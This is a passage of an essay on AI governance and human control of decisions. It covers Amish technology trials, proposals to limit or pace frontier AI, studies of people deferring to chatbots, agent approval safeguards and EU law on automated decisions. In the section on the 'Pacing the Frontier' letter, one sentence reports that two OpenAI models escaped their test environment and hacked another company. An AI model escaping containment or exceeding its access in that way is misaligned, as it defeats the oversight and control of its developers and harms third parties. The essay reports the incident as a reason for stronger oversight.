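The Old Order Amish, a group of Christian communities in North America, have been making decisions like this for more than a century. They use horses and buggies but don't reject technology as such. *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (2001), by the sociologist Donald Kraybill, is a study of their settlement in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania. Each church district has a few dozen families and its own *Ordnung*, a largely unwritten set of rules about how to live. Members review these rules twice a year before communion, which a district may postpone if members seriously disagree. Ministers and bishops have the most influence, but baptized women and men both vote.

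When a new device appears, the Amish ask what it would do to their families and congregation, and they often restrict it instead of banning it. Diane Zimmerman Umble's *Holding the Line* (1996) describes how this happened with the telephone. Some families had one at home in the early twentieth century, until quarrels over gossip helped persuade church leaders in Lancaster to forbid home telephones. Members still needed to call doctors and vets, so the church came to allow shared telephones in small sheds away from the house, where they wouldn't interrupt dinner. The rules on cars and tractors are similar. Members may hire a driver but not own a car, and in Lancaster they may use a tractor engine to power machines at the barn but have to use horses in the fields.

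Amish communities often put new devices through a trial. The writer Kevin Kelly, who visited several of these communities for *What Technology Wants* (2010), describes members who ask their bishop for permission to try something and agree to give it up if the community decides it does harm. The neighbors watch how it affects the family as well as the farm. This solves part of the problem with waiting, because one household takes the risk and everybody learns from it. Giving the device up is also fairly easy, since the neighbors still know how to work without it.

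Acting together gives the Amish bargaining power as well. In the late 1960s, dairies began requiring farmers to store milk in large refrigerated tanks, which normally ran on grid electricity. According to Kraybill, Lancaster's church leaders accepted the tanks, but with diesel engines for cooling and batteries for the stirrers, and the dairies agreed not to collect milk on Sundays. A farmer acting alone would probably have lost the buyer by insisting on these terms.

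The system doesn't always work smoothly. In the 1960s, Lancaster's leaders told farmers to get rid of some modern machines they were already using, and the dispute contributed to a split in which a number of families left the church. Even for the Amish, it is hard to take away something people have organized their work around. Still, selective refusal hasn't stopped the Amish from growing in number. There are now more than 400,000 of them, according to the Young Center at Elizabethtown College, and the population doubles about every twenty years. Most of their children choose to join the church.

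Much of this would not work for a nation. Unlike the Amish, the citizens of a large democracy don't agree on what they are protecting. The Amish also enforce their rules by shunning baptized members who break them, which can mean that their own families won't eat with them. A liberal state couldn't treat dissenters that way and shouldn't want to. Violations would also be harder to notice, because neighbors can't see an AI system on a laptop the way they can see a tractor in a field. Most importantly, the Amish live inside a country that provides hospitals, roads, courts, customers and an army. The United States still protects them if refusing a technology makes them poorer or weaker, whereas a nation that falls behind has no larger country to protect it.

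Some of their methods could still be useful elsewhere. A hospital or school system could let one site try an AI tool while the others continue as before, set a date for the decision, and say in advance that the answer may be no. It could also accept a tool for some uses and refuse it for others. Organizations already run many pilot projects, but they usually judge them by whether the tool works and seldom ask whether the staff could still manage without it.

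### Aguirre's limits on autonomous, general AI

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a way for a whole society to restrict AI while still using it. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. He considers three properties of AI systems: *autonomy* (how independently a system acts), *generality* (how broad its abilities are) and *intelligence* (how well it performs mental tasks). He doesn't object to powerful systems that lack one of them. A program that designs proteins can be highly intelligent but narrow, a self-driving car acts by itself but does a single job, and a chatbot may know about almost everything but wait for a person to direct it. He sees danger when one system has all three at or above the level of the best humans, because it could then replace people wholesale.

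Aguirre wants governments to prevent such systems and encourage "Tool AI" that people control. Companies would have to report how much computing power they use to train and run AI, and governments would set hard caps on both, enforced partly through security features built into the chips. Developers of systems that combined high levels of the three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful, while developers of more limited systems would get some legal protection. The riskiest systems would need extensive safety guarantees before anyone built them. These limits would apply whatever a system was for, unlike campaigns for human control of weapons, which deal with one kind of use.

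The reasoning is similar to the case for waiting. Aguirre doesn't rule out building more independent systems one day, but he thinks humanity should take that irreversible step deliberately and together, once it understands how to do so safely. Until then, in his view, tools could provide much of what people want from AI, including medical research and better education. If he is right about that, people would lose relatively little by waiting. But if the largest benefits come from systems that can run a research program by themselves, they would lose a lot, and some sick people would go without cures that such systems could have helped to find.

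The main objection is that a limit works only if nearly everyone accepts it. In the adoption game, a ban that binds both firms removes the payoff of 8 that tempts each of them, but a country outside a treaty could still get that payoff. Aguirre replies that only a handful of companies make the specialized chips, so governments could verify and enforce the caps through the supply chain. This is a good answer for the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of those chips. It becomes weaker as developers get the same results from less computing power, and it does little about powerful models that people have already downloaded. Strict limits are also becoming harder to impose. Personal agents such as OpenAI's dots already combine some autonomy with generality, so a government that adopted such limits might soon have to take away products that people use every day.

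These limits would also leave a lot of dependence in place. The cooperative's advisory service would count as a tool under almost any definition, and the farmers still couldn't stop using it.

### Pacing the frontier

Other proposals would slow the development of new AI systems without ruling any of them out. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expect that AI may soon automate much of AI research. They fear that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing that work. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that two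 of its models had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter.

The signers want to make stopping easier in case it becomes necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and some doubt that one would be wise. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signer, Danny Sawyer of Google, considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but would rather have a plan than a panicked reaction to a crisis. This makes the letter easier to support than a pause.

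Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for slower progress now, so that work on safety could keep up. On November 30 he followed this with an outline for American legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek summary of the plan, lists five rules:

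- Companies would assess the risks of models that they train or use internally, as well as those they release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with the kind of access employees have.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones.
- The authorities could block the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed set limits without matching progress on safeguards.

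Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, thinks the benefits are great, and believes companies can build it safely.

Whether companies could slow down without a law depends partly on how much racing endangers them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. Each chooses how fast to develop AI while knowledge about safety advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low, hold back out of self-interest when it is high, and may do either in between.

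The adoption game can illustrate the middle case. Suppose that if either firm races, there is an even chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A firm that races alone now expects 4 instead of 8, which is less than the 5 it would get if both held back. But if its rival is racing anyway, it expects 2 from joining in and only 0.5 from holding back. Each firm therefore does best by copying the other, so an agreement can hold without punishment as long as each believes the other is keeping to it. Such beliefs would not help in the layoff trap, because a firm there gains by automating even when it is sure its rivals won't.

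Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities from one another for a while, because a cheater can build up a lead before anyone responds. Evaluators inside the companies could help reveal these capabilities if they had enough access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also thinks a company could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed very little.

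The main objection to the November plan is that it would protect the companies that are already ahead. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who calls the plan "regulatory capture" because large AI companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and the makers of small custom models can't. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises a related worry from a different political direction. Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but he points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubts that the industry should police itself.

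Sacks's objection applies most strongly to audits and reports, which cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Congress could reduce that problem by exempting small developers or asking less of them. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in July, would base its requirements on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Limits on capability are less convenient for the leaders, because they apply first to whoever is in front. In the restrained outcome that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader stops and the follower catches up. An equal waiting period for everyone, however, slows the followers too and could preserve the leader's advantage.

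Other critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A ban would be simpler to state than a set of safety thresholds, but countries that don't join would pose the same problem for it as for Aguirre's limits.

The two governments that matter most have shown little interest in a slowdown so far. President Trump dismissed the September call for one and called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax." The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw the call as an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September, but VandeHei and Allen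 noted in early December that Congress had passed no new law.

For now, each company has to decide alone how long it can delay. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next advanced model by at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. It also plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone.

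## How advice from AI turns into decisions made by AI

People who use an AI system as an adviser can end up letting it decide for them without choosing to. Suppose a farmer in the cooperative with the free advisory service photographs a leaf and asks what disease it has. A few weeks later she asks what to spray. The advice works, so the next year she follows it without looking at the field first. The year after that, she lets the service order the spray and book the contractor, and learns from the invoice what it chose. She may overrule it at any point, so her formal control never changes.

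Each step saves the farmer time. She moves through the steps faster when the advice is good, because she seldom finds a mistake when she checks it. She also gets little practice at spotting mistakes. Many people stop at the first or second step, and many who go further lose nothing by it.

People seem willing to act on what a chatbot tells them. In a British trial with about 2,300 participants, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had some participants talk to a chatbot for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. About three quarters of them later said they had followed its advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationship problems with a chatbot every day for five days. Some used a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations or knew their answers to a long questionnaire, and others used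 one that knew nothing about them. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated use than on what it knew about them. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it can't separate the effect of talking to AI from that of answering the same questions every day. People don't accept all advice, though, and Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which few participants adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

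### Asking Claude what to do

The best evidence on how people hand personal decisions to a chatbot comes from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of disempowerment, which they illustrate with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. In *reality distortion*, the chatbot leads the person to believe something false, perhaps that the forest is only scrubland. In *value judgment distortion*, it leads them to rank economic needs above wildlife, although that ranking doesn't reflect what they care about. In *action distortion*, they have the chatbot write a public comment and submit it, although it doesn't express their view.

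AI models read the conversations, to protect users' privacy. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For action distortion, asking "should I send this now?" counted as mild, while handing over many decisions in different parts of life counted as severe. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale because it counts "moderate" as a match for "severe." The first filter also wrongly removed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations.

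The rates below combine figures from the paper with those in a summary by Anthropic. The last column counts conversations in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted against their own values.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reality distortion** | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| **Value judgment distortion** | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
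| **Action distortion** | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Action distortion, the kind closest to delegation, is the rarest kind at the severe level but the most common at the moderate level. The averages are low partly because many people use Claude for software, which accounted for about 40% of conversations and almost none of the problems. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, so a chatbot used mainly for personal advice could have a much higher overall rate.

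In the more serious conversations, some users came back dozens of times for romantic messages to send word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Others asked whether to shower or eat first. Sharma and colleagues also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and being in a vulnerable state. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one conversation in 300 and severe dependence in one in 2,500. Distortion generally became more common as each condition became more severe. Claude seldom pushed these users against their wishes, and mostly supplied the verdicts and scripts they asked for.

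To look for a trend, the study used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only briefly. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward personal topics can't fully explain the increase. New Claude models came out around that time, but the mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. And as models make fewer obvious mistakes, users have less reason to complain about them, so other problems make up a larger share of the rated conversations.

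Users gave a thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others. Their ratings fell below average when the conversation contained signs that they had acted against their own values, often statements of regret. But people who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. This is a problem for AI companies because they use human preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like and helps to steer training. On questions chosen to invite disempowering answers, it neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much, so ordinary training may not fix the problem.

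The study measures potential because a single conversation seldom reveals what a person values or what happened next. Somebody who asks for a breakup message may have made the decision months ago and only want help with the wording. The rates of severe potential therefore can't be read as rates of harm. The figures in the last column of the table, however, are probably too low, since a person who regrets a message a week later has little reason to tell the chatbot. Observing a habit of deferring as it forms would also require following the same user from month to month, which the study can't do.

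### Following wrong answers

Researchers can test whether people check advice by making some of it wrong. Psychologists did this with cockpit computers long before chatbots existed, and found what they called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flew a simulated plane whose instruments were always correct. Some also had a computer that told them what needed attention and was usually right. When the computer failed to mention an event, these students noticed it 59% of the time, while students without the computer noticed the same events 97% of the time. When the computer recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, the students using it followed the recommendation about two times in three.

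Expertise reduces people's tendency to follow wrong advice from AI, but doesn't remove it. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

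In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments of this kind with a chatbot and a total of 1,372 participants. The experiments used seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation in both cases.

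In the first experiment, 121 people without a chatbot got 46% of the questions right. The other 238 people had a chatbot and consulted it on just over half of the questions. They got 71% right when it was set to give the correct answer and 32% when it was set to give a wrong one. When people consulted it, they accepted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, scoring 77 on a 100-point scale compared with 65 for those without it. Across all the experiments, the gap in accuracy between good and bad advice had a Cohen's *h* of 0.82. This is a measure of the difference between two percentages, and researchers usually consider 0.8 large.

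Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender," meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from handing over a defined task, as one does with a calculator, and still thinking about the result. The 80% figure exaggerates how much the chatbot misled people. Many participants would have given its tempting wrong answers anyway, since people without a chatbot got more than half of their answers wrong. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the damage.

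Although the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people who had it averaged about 51%, five percentage points more than those without it. On these figures, any chatbot right more than 36% of the time would have improved the average. A real assistant would do far better than that on such questions, so the participants could reasonably have expected good advice.

Later experiments make it less likely that a reasonable expectation alone explains the results. In one, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every question whether they had been right. This raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20% to 42%. They still accepted more than half of the wrong advice, even though they could see that the chatbot had misled them on earlier questions. However, the stakes were tiny, and participants had only seven puzzles in which to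 learn whether to trust the chatbot.

Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, led by Hao-Ping Lee, surveyed 319 office and professional workers in 2025 who used generative AI at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of how they used it. Workers who had more confidence in the AI on a task reported less critical thinking about it, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Many said their effort had moved from producing work to checking and combining the AI's output. The survey can't establish that AI made anyone think less. It relied on workers' descriptions of their own thinking, and some seem to have treated less effort as less critical thinking. Nobody assessed the quality of the work. The workers may also have relaxed on the tasks where they had good reason to trust the AI.

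### Letting an agent act

In all these experiments, a person still had to type the answer, but a personal agent can make a choice and carry it out. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States in September 2026, with a free basic version. It connects to email, calendars, shops and payment services, and Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* notes that it can complete "low-risk" tasks without the user's approval. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), every purchase needs approval. For other tasks, users can let it act without asking and choose how long that permission lasts. A second AI agent checks Muse's actions against the user's permissions, and users can inspect a record of everything it has done.

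OpenAI's dots go further in deciding what to work on. When they have no task, they do research in the apps the user has connected. In that mode they can read but can't send messages or change anything, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks earlier is now $300 cheaper, looks up the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

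Most people would welcome that help, and it gives them more power-to, since few would have noticed the new price on their own. The owner's approval is a safeguard because nothing happens without it, but it covers only the last step. When a dot searches for an apartment, it may go through hundreds of listings and present five. The owner chooses freely among the five but has no practical way to judge the ones the dot left out. Approval gives people effective control only if they know enough about the alternatives to have a reason to say no.

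People also tend to require fewer approvals as they use an agent more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's study of Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software. New users let it act without any approvals in about a fifth of sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom. Their trust may be well founded, since they have watched it work. But a setting for how often an agent checks in, like the one in Muse, also lets people remove checks that annoy them but may still be needed.

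### Why organizations drop human review

Employers have a further reason to remove the person, which is that review can make results worse. Suppose an AI system decides 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 95 right. A reviewer overrides ten of its decisions, but eight of those were correct. That turns eight right answers into wrong ones and corrects two mistakes:

95 − 8 + 2 = 89

A more selective reviewer overrides only four decisions, all of which were wrong, and ends up with 99 right. Review improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides correct an error.

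The reviewer who overrode ten decisions may be competent. Someone who would get 89 of the 100 cases right alone would disagree with the AI about that often. A reviewer that accurate was useful when the AI got only 80 right. As the AI improves, reviewers must be much better at telling when to trust their own judgment, and there are fewer errors for them to correct. Once the AI gets 99 right, an employer who pays for a hundred reviews gains at most one more correct decision, even if the reviewer is perfect.

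The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which they rarely are. The reviewer who left 89 right corrected two errors and introduced eight, so the review was worthwhile if each corrected error would have done more than four times as much damage as each new one. A hospital might accept eight unnecessary scans to catch two missed tumors. An organization also has to find out which kind of reviewer it employs by following up a sample of overrides to see whether the reviewer was right. Some overrides can't be checked this way, because a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

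Anthropic recently made this argument for its own product, Claude Code, which normally asked users for permission before taking an action that might do damage. In August 2026, Anthropic started replacing those requests with an automated check that blocks risky actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of the requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one request for a clearly dangerous action among the routine ones. Only 143 of them refused it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same requests. The testers caught six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

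Anthropic benefits if customers let Claude Code run for longer, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. They also had to answer many small requests, which is a poor way to use a human reviewer. They refused about 17% of the dangerous requests early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. When Claude Code presented its users with whole plans, they rejected 39% of them. People seem to review much more carefully when the decisions are few and large enough to think about. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

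### What governments have handed over

Governments have announced bigger roles for AI than they are known to have given it. In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates said it would use AI to help write and amend laws, which it expected to make lawmaking 70% faster. That September, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and said it would free government contracts from corruption. Until then, Diella had helped citizens get documents from a government website. The government did not explain at the time what human oversight there would be. The formal decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so Diella's title is little evidence of who makes the decisions.

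The documented uses of chatbots in government are mostly drafting and advice. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters. The councilman who proposed it revealed only afterward that ChatGPT had written it. Sharma and colleagues mention that British members of Parliament appear to use AI to help write speeches. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. In all these cases, elected officials made the final decisions. The Porto Alegre councilors could read the ordinance before voting on it, and if they did, it mattered little that ChatGPT had written it.

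Recommendations can be harder to review than drafts. In 2025, ProPublica reported on an AI tool that the US Department of Veterans Affairs used to find contracts it could cancel. The tool read only about the first 2,500 words of each contract and sometimes got the value wrong by millions of dollars. It marked more than 2,000 contracts as candidates. The department said staff reviewed them before it cancelled anything, and ProPublica confirmed that at least two dozen of the marked contracts had ended. In 2024, Nevada announced a plan for an AI system to read the transcripts of unemployment appeals and recommend rulings, which a human referee would approve or change. Officials expected this to cut the work on some cases from hours to about five minutes. The plan can save that much time only if referees accept most of the recommendations without redoing the work.

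Michigan has one of the clearest records of what happens when a government lets software decide. Between 2013 and 2015, its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. A later review found that 85% of about 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong. Staff played some part in about 22,000 other cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong. This suggests that involving a person is weak protection if the process itself is bad, though the comparison doesn't prove that staff halved the error rate, because they may have handled different kinds of cases. Australia had a similar failure with Robodebt, which calculated welfare debts by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year. Officials had removed most of the human checking, and the government wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people before it stopped in 2019.

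MiDAS and Robodebt were much cruder than today's AI, and Robodebt's central error was simple arithmetic. A modern system might have avoided their mistakes. But the people accused would still have had as much trouble finding someone with the authority and knowledge to correct any mistakes it did make, which is partly why some laws require human review.

### When it makes sense to defer

One objection to this concern is that people should defer to a better judge, as patients defer to surgeons and passengers to pilots. Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational," and in their first experiment even a chatbot that was wrong half the time improved the average score. If an AI system gets 95 cases in 100 right and a person gets 89, a person who insists on deciding will make six more mistakes per hundred.

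This argument is sound under four conditions. Somebody must be able to check the answer to the question, so that the system's reliability can be tested. The case should resemble those on which the system proved reliable. The person shouldn't know anything important that the system lacks, and the system should serve that person's interests rather than, say, a pesticide manufacturer's. Diagnosing a common leaf disease meets these conditions quite well. A farmer who ignores an excellent diagnostic tool out of pride will probably lose part of the crop.

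What to spray depends partly on what the farmer cares about. One product might protect the harvest better, while another costs less and does less harm to the stream. A system can predict all three effects accurately, but the farmer still has to decide how much fish matter compared with money. Similarly, a fraud detector might be right in 95 of 100 cases. Depending on its setting, the five mistakes might all be accusations against innocent people or all be frauds it missed. Both settings are equally accurate, so a government has to decide which mistakes are worse.

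Someone who favors deferring to AI could reply that AI can learn people's values too, and may predict their choices better than they or their families can. When a patient can't speak, relatives usually say what treatment the patient would want, and a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives guessed correctly only 68% of the time. If an AI system predicted an unconscious patient's wishes more accurately, it would be hard to justify ignoring its predictions.

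Prediction is a weaker substitute when people can decide for themselves. They often work out what they value while they are choosing, and a prediction based on their past choices may preserve a preference they would have dropped. Sharma and colleagues' further claim that each person must discover their values for themselves seems too strong, since people learn a great deal about what matters from parents, friends and books. An AI system could help in the same way. It could tell the farmer what each spray would do to the stream and ask how much she minds. She might then choose the cheaper spray, and she could explain why to a neighbor downstream.

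## Keeping chosen decisions in human hands

People can carefully review only so many decisions. When Anthropic paid testers to review an AI agent's actions, the testers got worse at refusing dangerous ones as the requests piled up. A society that wants humans to make some decisions therefore has to choose which ones, and probably has to let AI handle many of the rest.

### Choosing which decisions to reserve

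A decision might belong with humans because a mistake would do irreversible harm, the state is using force against someone, the choice is about values, or the decision changes the rules on what AI may decide. In familiar cases, some of these reasons apply and others don't.

| | Irreversible harm | Coercion by the state | Choice about values | Changes the rules of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
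| **Reading a medical scan** | Sometimes | No | Only in how cautious to be | No |
| **Prison sentence** | Yes, for the years served | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| **Military strike** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| **Constitutional amendment** | Usually not | Not directly | Yes | Sometimes |

The risk of irreversible harm doesn't settle whether a person or an AI system should decide, though it is the most intuitive test. Suppose a radiologist misses 15 of every 100 tumors and an AI system misses 12. Reserving scans for radiologists would delay diagnosis for three more of those patients, and that harm may be irreversible too. The test is more useful for deciding when to get a second opinion or wait. An officer who holds fire can usually still fire an hour later, but can't take back a strike on the wrong house. But a warship may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so navies have long used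 guns that fire at missiles automatically. The captain decides beforehand when to switch the gun on and what it may shoot at.

The coercion test reserves prison sentences for human judges, even though AI might predict better. In a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could have cut the number of defendants held in jail by up to 42% with no increase in crime. Relying on human judges can therefore mean that people sit in jail because a judge guessed wrong. But bail depends mostly on a prediction, while a sentence also expresses how much punishment someone deserves. A prisoner can reasonably ask for a judge who gives reasons and whom a higher court can overrule. Courts could keep these safeguards and still gain some accuracy by showing judges the AI's forecast and asking them to explain any departure from it.

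Nearly every decision involves values, so applying the values test case by case would reserve far too many decisions for humans. Often people can settle the question of values once. Those running a screening program can decide how many false alarms they will accept for each extra tumor found, then let a system apply that policy to a million scans. It is harder to settle in advance how many civilian deaths a military target could justify, or how much mercy a defendant should receive because of their childhood, because people often work out what they think is fair by looking at the case.

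Countries can repeal a bad constitutional amendment, as the United States did in 1933 with its ban on alcohol, so the irreversible-harm test would let most amendments through. An amendment that let an AI system choose the judges who rule on its powers would be much harder to undo. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* as the ability to set attainable goals, reliably achieve them and reset them later. They observe that people can lose low-level control while keeping higher-level control. A city that lets AI time its traffic lights still controls its transport policy, as long as it can reverse that decision.

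For this reason, the rules of delegation matter most. People who keep control of those rules can at least try to take back anything else they have handed over. The test also applies to small decisions, such as whether a personal agent may extend its own permission to act without asking. Applying all four tests, a country could let AI read most scans, leave sentencing and military strikes to human judges and commanders, and give no AI system a vote or veto over its own powers.

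### What the law requires now

The European Union has some of the most detailed rules. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A separate directive has a similar rule for police and criminal courts.

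Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organization could seemingly avoid it by paying someone to click "approve." The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about Schufa, a German agency that scores people's creditworthiness. Banks made the loan decisions, but a low score led them to refuse in almost all cases, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court therefore counted the score itself as an automated decision. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*.

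The court looked at how the banks used the score, which is a better test than whether a human was present, though it can still mislead. When staff follow the recommendation almost every time, they may never look at the file, or the recommendation may almost always be right. To find out which, somebody has to re-examine a sample of cases from scratch.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported in March that an early compromise draft among the member states dropped the change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, and talks will begin once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance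 but raise privacy concerns*. NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* states that the existing rules remain fully in force until Parliament and the member states agree on a final text.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals with the design of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI used in hiring, credit, policing and courts. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

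- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar

When AI identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments may waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control if it is disproportionate under the law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest, so the coercion test would require the second person there most of all.

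None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to December 2, 2027 for AI used in areas such as hiring and justice, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists medical devices among those products. A court's sentencing tool would therefore come under Article 14 about eight months before a hospital's scan-reading tool.

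High-risk AI systems already on the market when the EU AI Act's rules for them take effect are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2, 2030. In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the act, warns that a hiring system sold before December 2027 could stay outside it indefinitely. This gives companies a reason to sell risky systems early. AI products change so often that many will probably lose the exemption within a few years, but a company could put off an improvement to keep it.

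The AI Act doesn't cover military systems. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," a phrase that can be interpreted in many ways. The clearest international commitment came in Lima on November 16, 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, Congress made it American policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. In late 2025, more than 100 countries backed a United Nations resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

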